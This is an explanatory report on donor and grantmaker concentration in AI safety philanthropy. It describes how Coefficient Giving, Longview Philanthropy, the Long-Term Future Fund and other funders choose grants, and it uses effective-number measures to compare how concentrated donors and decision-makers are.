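# Donor concentration and grantmaker concentration in AI safety funding

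## Who gives the money and who decides where it goes

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Companies and governments fund part of this work, and philanthropy funds much of the rest. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026.

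The grants pay researchers in nonprofits, in universities or working independently to study how AI systems work, test them for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to control them. They also fund policy research and advocacy, fellowships that train newcomers, and the first years of new organisations.

The people who fund AI safety work are often not the people who choose the grants, so funding can be concentrated in two ways. Donor concentration is high when a few donors give most of the money, and decision concentration is high when a few people or organisations choose most of the grants. A field can have one without the other, and reducing one may leave the other unchanged.

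### Donors, grantmakers and advisers

A donor is a person or institution whose money funds grants, which are gifts for some purpose. Some donors read proposals themselves, but most large donors lack the time or specialist knowledge and let someone else choose which proposals to fund.

A grantmaker is a person who decides on grants, or whose recommendations the donor normally follows. The definition includes recommendations because the people who choose grants in practice often lack the legal authority to approve them. Coefficient Giving's staff, for example, investigate grants for a few very large donors and a growing number of others, but generally cannot pay a grant themselves. They send a formal recommendation to another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and then decides. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* reports that over 99.5 percent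 of the grants its own managers had approved were then funded, and that in most of the exceptions the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone. Its staff are therefore grantmakers under this definition.

A deciding body is an organisation or panel whose grantmakers work under one strategy or one approval process. A foundation with forty programme officers is a single deciding body if one director signs off every grant. The boundary is not always clear. At Coefficient, for example, certain senior staff can recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval, so each of them is almost a separate deciding body for that pool.

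A philanthropic adviser, such as Longview Philanthropy, recommends grants to donors, who make the final decision. Longview's staff investigate a proposal in two rounds. If at least two of them regard it as exceptional, they send the donors a written report, which includes the best case against the grant, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*. Longview also runs multi-donor funds, in which several contributors pool their money and one body, Longview's staff, decides how to spend it. The same employees can therefore advise on some grants and decide on others. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes one such fund, aimed at donors of more than $100,000.

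A count of donors can mislead, mainly because many donors may rely on the same few advisers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient posting as lukeprog (2026), wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this capital depended on "a tiny number" of advisers. The post was a job advertisement, so Muehlhauser had a reason to stress the shortage of grantmakers. But if he is even roughly right, the number of donors can grow a lot with little change in the number of people choosing grants.

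### The stages of a grant decision

A grant passes through several hands, and it helps to separate four stages.

Before any proposal arrives, someone decides what sort of work the money is for. This strategy rules out most possible grants without anyone having to reject them. Longview's staff first look for important, neglected problems where quick progress is possible, then for the sub-fields where extra money would achieve most. Sometimes the donor sets the strategy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field, lists speed limits on AI development and off-switches among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major AI safety donor.

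Someone then has to find and screen proposals, and funders differ widely in how they do this. Coefficient finds most of its recipients itself, and the Astralis Foundation, a pooled funder based in the UK and Sweden, does not take unsolicited requests. Others publish a request for proposals and screen the applications they receive. In a round that closed in July 2026, a new programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money. Whoever screens proposals has a great deal of power, even without authority to approve grants, because the people who approve them see only the proposals that pass screening.

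A typical Coefficient investigation lasts one to three months. The investigator then writes up the case for a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks whether to approve the grant. Elsewhere, the donor approves each grant directly. 80,000 Hours notes that these donors usually know less about the field than the grantmaker and give more weight to whether a grant excites them personally.

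Finally, a donor can turn down a grant, exclude a whole category of work, or stop giving altogether. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, excluded whole categories when it stopped funding some of the causes within Coefficient's programmes. The 99.5 percent figure is good evidence that donors seldom intervene at the last step, but it doesn't measure their influence on earlier ones. A grantmaker has little reason to spend three months investigating a grant the donor would dislike, so a donor who almost never refuses a grant may still have had a large influence on which grants came up for approval.

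A funding arrangement, whether a married couple's foundation or a website open to anyone, can be described by who sets the strategy, who finds and screens proposals, who approves grants, and who can refuse or leave. Longview works in two ways, and its staff find and screen the proposals in both. When Longview advises a donor, the donor approves each grant and can refuse any of them. When a donor gives to the Frontier AI Fund, Longview's staff approve the grants, and an unhappy donor's main recourse is to stop giving.

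### Few or many donors, few or many grantmakers

In a hypothetical field where donors give $100 million a year, grantmakers count as independent if each can fund a project that the others have turned down.

In the simplest case, one couple supplies the whole $100 million, and three employees of their foundation choose the grants under one director. An applicant the director rejects has no other funder to apply to. Schmidt Sciences is organized roughly this way. Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund it, and Manifund estimates that two of its staff work on AI safety.

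Suppose a thousand donors giving $100,000 each replaced the couple, while the director and the three employees still decided where the money went. The funding would be much safer, since losing any one donor would cut the field's budget by only 0.1%, but the rejected applicant would be in the same position as before. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which it is now closing, worked this way. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, which Longview's grantmakers disbursed.

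The couple could instead replace the director with ten people, giving each $10 million to grant largely on their own judgement. People with budgets of this kind are called regrantors. An applicant could then approach any of the ten, but all ten would lose their funding if the couple lost its fortune or its interest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the nearest large real example, a 2025 round in which twelve people evaluated grants for Tallinn alone, although an algorithm combined their valuations and they did not each have a separate budget.

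Finally, a thousand donors may spread their money across ten regrantors who each decide separately where it goes. Manifund, which publishes the funder digest, also runs a grant platform that comes close to this arrangement, since anyone can give there directly to a project or to a regrantor of their choice.

When a field has few donors, it risks losing much of its funding if one of them stops giving, while having few grantmakers makes it more likely that one person's mistake about a project goes uncorrected.

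### The effective number

A plain headcount of donors is a poor measure of concentration, because it gives someone who contributes $50 the same weight as someone who contributes $50 million. The usual remedy is the effective number. Write each donor's share of the money as a fraction, square the shares, add the squares, and divide one by the total:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Suppose three donors supply 60, 30 and 10 percent of the $100 million. The squares of their shares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, and 1 / 0.46 is about 2.2. The funding is therefore about as concentrated as if it came from 2.2 donors of equal size. If the three had given equal amounts, the result would have been exactly 3.

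The sum of squares, 0.46, is the chance that two dollars picked at random from the field came from the same donor. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, and competition authorities use the sum of squares to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. The formula squares the shares so that large ones dominate the result. If a thousand small donors replaced the one who gives 10 percent, the headcount would rise from 3 to 1,002, but the effective number would rise only from 2.17 to 2.22.

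The formula works equally well for deciders. Each decider's share is then the fraction of the money that this person or body directs, whoever owns it. Since donors and deciders divide up the same $100 million differently, the same field can have two quite different scores. Here are the three donors again, with four ways of choosing their grants:

| How the three donors choose grants | Effective number of donors | Effective number of deciders |
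|---|---|---|
| All three follow the same adviser | 2.2 | 1 |
| The largest and smallest follow one adviser; the other has its own staff | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Each has its own staff | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Each divides its money among separate regrantors with $10 million apiece | 2.2 | 10 |

Nothing about the donors differs from one row to the next.

An effective number depends only on the sizes of the shares, so it doesn't capture whether donors are likely to lose money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies do. If so, a crash in AI valuations could hit most of the field's donors at once.

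The scores are also averages over a whole field, which can hide how much an individual grantee depends on one funder. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes testing for over-concentration by whether another funder could take over as a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew. Ten equal funders who each keep to their own speciality would have an effective number of 10 but fail this test for every grantee they support.

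### What diversity of the field could mean

People who worry about concentrated funding mostly fear that good work goes unfunded because the few people who choose grants do not see its value. They want a diverse field, which could mean several things.

Variety in AI safety funding could mean supporting a range of research agendas or a range of theories about how AI goes wrong. Some researchers work on interpretability, which means trying to read the inner workings of AI models, while others study how to supervise a model that nobody trusts, or what happens when many AI agents interact. Funders also differ in the dangers they focus on. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced ones. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin includes the concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on human development among its concerns. A funder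 who thinks the main danger is a race between companies will look for treaties and inspection schemes, while one who fears engineered pathogens will pay for biological defences.

Funders also differ in the kinds of recipient they support and in how much risk they accept. Coefficient Giving can support nonprofits, universities, individual researchers, companies and projects that involve lobbying, whereas Schmidt Sciences focuses on academic research. Longview calls its approach "hits-based", meaning that it accepts many failures in the hope of a few very large successes. *We need unhobbled donors*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, predicts that important bets with highly uncertain outcomes will probably stay unfunded even as far more money arrives. That would mean willingness to take risks is scarcer than money.

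More donors may not widen the range of work that gets funded. Ten new donors who all follow one adviser may only add money to that adviser's list of projects. Separate staff do not guarantee a wider range either. Lewars, who runs an advisory business for donors and favours more large funders, concedes that new foundations might bring little variety of thought if they hire from the same pool of like-minded people, though he expects that they could find good staff outside it. This problem is called correlated judgement, the tendency of grantmakers to approve, reject and overlook the same things. Conversely, a single donor may support a wide range of work. Schmidt Sciences, for example, funds research that advances AI capabilities as well as research on safety.

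*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) divides diversity into three components: how many types there are, how evenly things are spread among them, and how much the types differ. Effective numbers cover the first two but treat all types as completely different. In the paper's example, three industries of equal size each employ three occupations, and their effective number is 3 whatever the occupations are. Once overlap is taken into account, the number stays at 3 if no two industries share an occupation, but falls to about 1.9 if each pair shares a different one. The same calculation can be applied to grantmakers and the kinds of project they would support, in which case three grantmakers with identical preferences would count as one.

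A direct measure of diversity would sort the grants by agenda, theory of harm or type of recipient and calculate an effective number for each. Ten equal donors who all funded only interpretability would score 10 on donors and 1 on agendas, while one donor who split the money evenly among four agendas would score 1 on donors and 4 on agendas. The result depends on how the analyst defines the categories. An analyst who puts all technical research in one category will find less diversity than one who separates interpretability from the supervision of untrusted models, even if both use the same grants.

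## Coefficient Giving: one staff serving a growing number of donors

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away their fortune. They worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell on a research project, GiveWell Labs, which took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and is now Coefficient Giving. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Good Ventures still has no employees. Tuna, who chairs Coefficient, said in an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the couple had always meant the organization's research to serve other donors too.

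In November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join. Each programme had been an internal division working on one cause, such as AI or farm animal welfare. The same staff still choose the grants. Two funds outside AI already worked this way. The Lead Exposure Action Fund raised over $125 million from twelve partners to reduce lead poisoning, and the Abundance and Growth Fund launched with $120 million to speed up economic growth and technological progress.

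### How much of the outside money goes to AI

Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through Coefficient in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2025 they gave over $200 million, out of a total of over $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If Good Ventures gave the other four-fifths, the effective number of donors was at most about 1.6, however many people gave the remaining fifth.

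Those totals cover every cause, and AI probably accounts for a small part of the outside money. Outside donors gave more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). If "mostly" means more than half, roughly $150 million at most was left for all other causes, including economic growth, farm animals and AI. AI therefore probably received no more than tens of millions of dollars a year from outside donors. Coefficient does not appear to have published the actual figure.

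Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the AI fund's page lists Good Ventures as the only partner. This is weak evidence that the fund had no other donors, because Coefficient names only donors who agree to be named. Other AI donors may also use Coefficient without giving through the fund. By October 2025 its staff were advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety, typically helping them with their own giving instead of pooling the money (Coefficient Giving, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, 2025). In May 2026 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, put the number of other AI funders at "dozens", some with billions of dollars to give, so outside money could soon matter much more than it did in 2025.

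Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from September 2026, puts its total AI spending at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Most of the 2026 money still comes from one couple, since Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures that year.

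80,000 Hours gives a figure of over $400 million for 2025, which is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million. Manifund also arrived at about $400 million, by adding up the published grants of two funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. Coefficient's figure covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", a description that does not mention policy work. The totals probably differ because the sources count different work as AI safety.

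### How staff find and investigate grants

Many grants start as a staff member's idea, before there is an applicant. Muehlhauser divides his team's work into answering proposals, renewing past grants and creating new grantees. To create a grantee, staff identify something the field lacks, look for a person who could found an organisation to supply it, and help that person get started. His team has moved towards creating grantees because it expects powerful AI sooner than it used to, and it closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this.

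The staff publish some of the gaps they have identified. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how AI models should behave, and security software for AI developers. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives.

Even staff who mainly handle proposals influence what those proposals contain. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel, who works on technical safety, describes spending most of the time trying to get better proposals rather than sorting applications. This includes writing calls for proposals, pitching research agendas to promising researchers and pushing applicants towards more ambitious plans. A Coefficient grantmaker may therefore have chosen the problem, recruited the applicant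 and suggested the budget before recommending the grant.

In the 2025 letter, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Coefficient used to fund anything whose expected good per dollar cleared a common bar, whatever the strategy behind it. Berger thinks this made staff more open to what grantees knew, but also that many of the best grants came from staff who set out to create something. He wants to keep some of both approaches and expects the balance to vary between teams.

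Once there is a candidate, the investigator first talks with them and, for many grants, writes a short note to find out whether senior colleagues are interested. The investigation that follows takes about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time and covers the planned work, the likely obstacles and what the grantee would do with grants of different sizes. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months, according to Coefficient Giving, but staff can move much faster. In 2026, 12 days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, they approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

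Trainees do some of the first reading of proposals. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which newcomers process incoming proposals and help to investigate grants under Mendel. MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, is itself a Coefficient grantee. If grantmakers train in the programmes their field funds, their judgements are likely to be somewhat correlated, although one placement is too little evidence to show how much.

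Investigators often know the people they investigate. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires them to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might benefit from a grant. The legal team can then recommend telling the approvers about the connection, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator. Its recommendation depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, and one is harder to find in a field with few grantmakers.

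### Who signs off, and how free a programme officer is

Tuna used to approve individual grants herself. Around 2016 every recommendation needed the signatures of both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the organisation's executive director. In 2017 Open Philanthropy set out how far the two would defer to its programme officers, the specialists in charge of each area, in what it called the 50/40/10 rule:

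- Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and support the case for at least 50 percent of an officer's grantmaking.
- Up to 40 percent could go to grants that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more, even if the case had not persuaded them.
- Up to 10 percent could go to grants that met neither condition, subject to basic checks for risks to the organisation.

This rule gave the donor a say over most of the money, although an officer could spend up to half of the total on grants that Tuna did not fully support. Open Philanthropy hoped that she and Karnofsky would eventually do little more than spot-check a claim or two.

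Managers and senior leadership now approve grants, and the process does not require Tuna's signature. During 2026 Coefficient moved more decisions to the staff who know most about each grant. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. Pairs of grantmakers also recommend very large sums, which may need further approval. Mendel and a colleague, Matt MacDermott, recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Muehlhauser and Catherine Brewer recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

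Tuna's influence now seems to come mainly from chairing the board and from Good Ventures' power to decide what it will not fund. The board makes at least some of the large decisions about how to divide money between causes. For example, GiveWell reports that in December the board approved the amount set aside for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she had been slower than her colleagues to feel the urgency of AI safety, and that trusting them had helped change her mind. That suggests the staff have influenced the donor's priorities as well as carrying them out.

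As of March 2026, four people led the AI work. Peter Favaloro was in charge of technical safety, Muehlhauser of governance and policy, and Eli Rose of capacity building, which brings people into the field and trains them. Claire Zabel led a team planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years. Manifund estimates that about 70 full-time staff work on AI safety at Coefficient. The technical team alone gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024.

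For an applicant looking for a second opinion, Coefficient's four teams are closer to one decider than to four, even though approval is so close to the investigators. Most of the teams divide the field by subject, so a researcher whom the technical team turns down would gain little by applying to the policy team. Zabel's team is a partial exception, since its remit cuts across subjects. The teams also have the same leadership, main donor and hiring process.

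Outsiders can check only part of this. In its early years Open Philanthropy published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, but it stopped as it grew. Staff now decide whether to publish a page for each approved grant, as Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes, and Coefficient Giving's privacy policy allows exceptions where publication could put people at risk. Manifund found 226 published AI grants for 2025. The technical team alone made over 200 that year, so unless the other teams made only a couple of dozen between them, many grants are missing from the public record. The grant pages also leave out rejected proposals, which an outsider would need to find out whether different grantmakers overlook the same things.

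### What a partner donor controls

A donor who joins one of Coefficient's funds chooses the cause, such as lead poisoning or AI, but the staff choose the grants, so the donor cannot direct money to one kind of AI research within the AI fund. Even the choice of cause may have less effect than it appears to. If outside donors put $50 million into the AI fund, Good Ventures could put in $50 million less and spend it on global health, leaving the AI fund no larger than before. Good Ventures is currently increasing its giving, so an exact offset seems unlikely, but the final split between causes depends on its response.

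Donors can have more influence while a fund is taking shape. Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds* presents the Lead Exposure Action Fund as the product of staff research. Staff studied the problem, made exploratory grants, began a four-year strategy in 2023 and assembled the twelve partners over the following year. The announcement of Coefficient Giving's new name adds that a donor had independently decided to prioritise lead and suggested the pooled fund. An early donor with a large sum can evidently help decide to create a fund, while later donors mostly choose whether to join it.

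Donors who want to choose their own grants can ask for a custom portfolio. Coefficient's staff draw up a menu of grants to suit the donor's interests, and the donor picks from it. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* mentions a private donor who selects AI safety and farm animal grants one at a time. Like the donors Longview advises, this donor can refuse any grant, but the staff decide what goes on the menu. The service is free, according to Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us*, and Coefficient aims it at people who give at least $250,000 a year.

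How much a custom portfolio spreads decisions depends on how often donors decline recommended grants. A donor who accepts nearly all of them has in effect left the choice to Coefficient's staff, while one who funds a third and looks elsewhere for other grants is making real decisions. Coefficient has not published how often its partners decline.

### More donors, the same grantmakers

New donors to Coefficient make the field's funding less dependent on Good Ventures, but they may also give Coefficient's staff a larger share of the field's decisions. Suppose donors give $100 million a year to a field. One donor gives $60 million through Coefficient, and four others, each with its own staff, give $10 million apiece. The effective number of donors and the effective number of deciders are both 2.5.

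Now a new donor arrives with $20 million. If this donor hires a separate staff, the effective number of donors and the effective number of deciders both rise to 3.3. If the money goes through Coefficient, the effective number of donors still rises to 3.3, but the effective number of deciders falls to 2.1, because Coefficient now directs $80 million of the $120 million total.

The fall to 2.1 does not necessarily harm anyone. The four independent funders have as much to spend as before, and an applicant whom Coefficient rejects can still approach all of them. If the newcomer would otherwise have given nothing, the field has gained $20 million. The loss is clearer if one of the four independent funders dismisses its staff and follows Coefficient's advice. The effective number of donors then stays at 2.5, but the effective number of deciders falls to 1.9, and applicants have one fewer place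 to apply.

Most of Coefficient's partners seem more like the newcomer than the donor who dismisses a staff. Liz Givens, its director of partnerships, told the Associated Press that they tend to be individuals with large ambitions who are not necessarily looking to build a foundation or a big team. Without Coefficient, many would probably give less or give later. Others might go to a different adviser, such as Longview, in which case Coefficient's growth would draw donors away from an independent decider. So adding donors lowers donor concentration, but its effect on decision concentration depends on what those donors would have done otherwise.

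### The case for a shared staff

Donors who share a staff don't have to compete for the few people who can do the work. Anna McKelvey, who joined the effort on lead poisoning, gives with her husband Jim, a co-founder of the payments company Square. She told the Associated Press that sharing a staff also keeps donors from duplicating work. This matters more when experienced staff are scarce, as Muehlhauser argues they are in AI safety.

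He also argues that a single staff accumulates experience. Coefficient's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and seen the results. Investigators typically check in with grantees about every six months and hear things in private that other funders do not. Their early grants include $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, which was then a side project of some people around Stanford and had five fellows in its first cohort. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when it was a little-known nonprofit, and a commenter on Muehlhauser's post called that grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight. These examples don't show how good the staff's judgement has been overall, since people on each side pick the grants that suit them.

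The blogger Scott Alexander challenged Muehlhauser on whether all this experience was necessary. Alexander had sometimes served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary grantmakers spend a month or two on a round. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may have unmet needs because it wants money from elsewhere, because its extra spending would fall below Coefficient's bar, or because Coefficient's staff have not had time to look at it again. He added that he knew specific things that made him doubt some of the grantees the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported.

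Private information of this kind can prevent bad grants, which is a good reason to have a permanent staff. But outsiders cannot check it, so if Coefficient's staff have misread a grantee, other funders may never learn why Coefficient held back. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient share its reasons with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That would let both funders use the information, though it might also lead them to make the same mistakes.

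Open Philanthropy wrote around 2016 that it required as few people as possible to agree to each grant, because a specialist can act on knowledge that would be hard to explain to a large group. It thought this made long-term, risky grants easier to approve. This is a good reason to let one or two people decide a grant, but it does not favour having only one organisation. Ten funders could each let a single specialist decide, which would give applicants ten specialists to approach.

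### Coefficient's call for more funders

In October 2025, a few weeks before it changed its name, Coefficient claimed in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that its staff could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Such a gap can exist because Good Ventures stays out of some areas, even when they contain the best grants available. For example, some conservative groups working on AI policy may be a poor fit for it. A new donor with different limits can therefore widen the range of funded work even by following the same staff's advice, because the staff can recommend grants they had already found but Good Ventures would not fund.

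Grantees also need more than one source of money. A right-of-centre policy group gains credibility from having right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from having European donors. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source. If a grantee will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else allows Good Ventures to give another dollar. Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage other donors to give.

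A second donor protects a grantee less if both donors rely on the same advice. A group that gets half its budget from Good Ventures and half from another donor whom Coefficient advises could lose both halves if Coefficient's staff changed their minds about it, even though its two sources of money look independent on paper.

Coefficient also argued that the field was too small. It estimated that philanthropic funding to limit climate change ($9 billion to $15 billion in 2023) was about 20 times that for AI safety in 2024. Growth in Coefficient's own AI grants since then has probably narrowed the gap.

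Only one of the reasons Coefficient gave requires donors to think differently from it. Its staff wrote that Coefficient and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and that other funders could correct their blind spots. As an example, they said Coefficient was slow to act when improvements in AI made technical safety research more productive, and was still catching up in 2025. Meanwhile, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a separate pool with its own grantmaker, was funding some of that research.

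Those grants could go ahead because someone outside Coefficient had money and a different view of the opportunity. A donor following Coefficient's recommendations at the time would probably have missed the opportunity too. Coefficient's staff advise donors themselves but also refer them to that fund and to Longview. Their call for donors can therefore increase the number of people making independent funding decisions, provided some of the donors who respond give their money elsewhere.

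## Pooled funds with many donors and few deciders

In 2025, 2,171 donors gave an average of about $690 each to the Emerging Challenges Fund, and grantmakers at Longview Philanthropy used the total of $1.5 million to make six grants. Some of the money went to groups working on AI policy in the US and Europe, and some to groups that test AI systems or study how they could help someone misuse biology. The effective number of donors would have been 2,171 if they had all given the same amount, while the effective number of deciders was 1.

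### Longview's public fund and its private clients

The Emerging Challenges Fund was a sideline for Longview, which mainly advises people who give more than $1 million a year. These clients can give directly to organisations that Longview's staff recommend or contribute to one of its funds, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. Longview directed over $50 million in 2025 and expects to direct much more in 2026.

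In 2025 Longview extended its top AI recommendations to people who give over $100,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy's *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* says the staff recommend projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full, projects that can only take money from certain kinds of donor, such as those from a particular country, and projects that would benefit from having more donors. Longview's staff therefore consider larger funders' decisions when choosing grants. This makes them less likely to duplicate Coefficient's grants, although they may often top up organisations that Coefficient already supports.

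The Frontier AI Fund, one of Longview's private funds, raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations by September 2025. Together with the public fund, it accounts for roughly a quarter of the $50 million. The rest went through Longview's other funds, which cover nuclear weapons and the possible sentience of AI systems, or came from clients who approved each grant themselves. Longview does not appear to have published the split between these funds and clients, so it is unclear how much of the money a donor could have vetoed.

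Longview set up the public fund to make "legible" grants, meaning ones whose value an outsider could understand, and published an annual report on them. It reports on its private funds only to their donors, which lets those funds support riskier or confidential projects. Small donors' money therefore went to a narrower range of grants, but anyone could inspect them.

The same staff sometimes directed both kinds of money to one recipient. In 2024, for example, Longview Philanthropy recommended funding informal talks between American and Chinese experts, and the public fund and some of Longview's clients jointly paid for them. The grantee's accounts showed two sources of money for a project that one set of grantmakers had chosen.

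Longview is closing the public fund, which stopped taking donations in 2026 and will make its last grants late in the year. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, running a public fund across several causes takes sustained time and attention, and Longview's advantage lies in advising major donors. The sums support this explanation, since the fund granted a little over $3.5 million in four years, about a third of what the Frontier AI Fund paid out in nine months. Its four managers were Longview's chief executive, two specialists in nuclear weapons and one in AI. The field may lose up to 2,000 donors when the fund closes, but the four managers will continue to direct other people's money.

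### The Long-Term Future Fund and its relatives

The Long-Term Future Fund, started in 2017, specialised in small, early grants. It belonged to EA Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. According to EA Funds, the fund had made over 820 grants totalling just under $35 million by August 2026, an average of a little over $40,000. Some were much smaller. In *May 2023 to March 2024*, Linch Zhang describes a $1,500 grant that paid for computing time for Joshua Clymer's first technical safety project.

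Anyone could donate to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and a small group of managers chose the grants. Most of the managers worked part-time by design, and spent most of their time doing the kind of work the fund paid for, such as research or running organisations. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains this design in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with that work and find it hard to build conviction in promising ideas that others overlook or look down on. In August 2026 the managers announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund.

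Muehlhauser, by contrast, argues for a permanent staff at Coefficient because he values the private knowledge that staff build up by following grantees for years. The two kinds of grantmaker probably make different mistakes. A working researcher may spot a good idea early but know little about how the applicant's past projects went, while a full-time grantmaker may know the applicant well but misjudge the idea. Grantmakers are more likely to catch each other's errors in a field that has both kinds than in one that has only the better kind.

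Parikh also describes how the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which was legally responsible for the fund, influenced its grants alongside the donors and managers. The grants Parikh was most excited about, including grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics, often carried legal or reputational risks for CEA. Parikh ended up "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities", so CEA could affect which grants were made without having to reject any.

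When the managers closed the fund, they decided what to do with the remaining balance of about $3.7 million. Around $2.8 million is going to existing applicants and similar projects, partly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform shared by several funders. The other $0.9 million or so went to start a successor with a different team. Parikh argued that the old fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team should not inherit its name. Yet the donors who had trusted those people had no say in giving a quarter of the balance to others. The managers defended the decision by saying their duty to donors was to do as much good as possible with the money, within the fund's purpose.

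The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Parikh is an adviser. The fund takes donations of any size and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. EA Funds is also hiring a second full-time grantmaker. It chose this model, nearly the opposite of Parikh's, because it had concluded that its Animal Welfare Fund's growth came mainly from its head going full-time and hiring a strong team.

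Lundin's team takes applications from anyone at any time because it expects some of its best grants to go to projects that no funder would have thought to request. Coefficient's staff often start with a gap in the field and look for someone to fill it. A small fund that takes applications from anyone could therefore widen the range of funded work more than one would expect from its budget.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2023 for donors who wanted to support only AI safety. An early version of its *About* page lists a team of five, including Parikh and Oliver Habryka, another Long-Term Future Fund manager. The team chooses the grants and raises money for its own costs separately, so all donations, minus payment fees, go to grantees. ARM Fund does not appear to have published a total for its grants. For some time after the launch,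 its *Grants* page showed only grants that its team had recommended at the Long-Term Future Fund.

Dividing one team's work between two funds let donors choose a cause but added no new grantmakers. As at Coefficient, donors had only partial control over which cause they funded, because many applicants were likely to approach both funds and a donation to ARM could let the older fund spend more of its money on preventing pandemics.

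### One manager and $30 million

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has more money than any of these small funds, and about one full-time staff member. JueYan Zhang, who spent a decade as a hedge fund manager, has run it since September 2023, according to his Schmidt Sciences staff profile, *JueYan Zhang*. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that the fund has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. It has sent $4.6 million through Manifund to 46 projects, an average of $100,000 each.

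The fund's donors each give between $100,000 and $10 million a year, and it has no application process, according to draft notes by Manifold Markets (2025) that may be out of date. Zhang contacts promising projects, or they contact him, and he appears to choose the grants himself. This suits the fund, which its founder designed to move quickly. It was one of the funders that supported technical research while Coefficient was slow to act. But nobody else at the fund can correct Zhang's mistakes, and researchers he has never heard of may not know the money exists.

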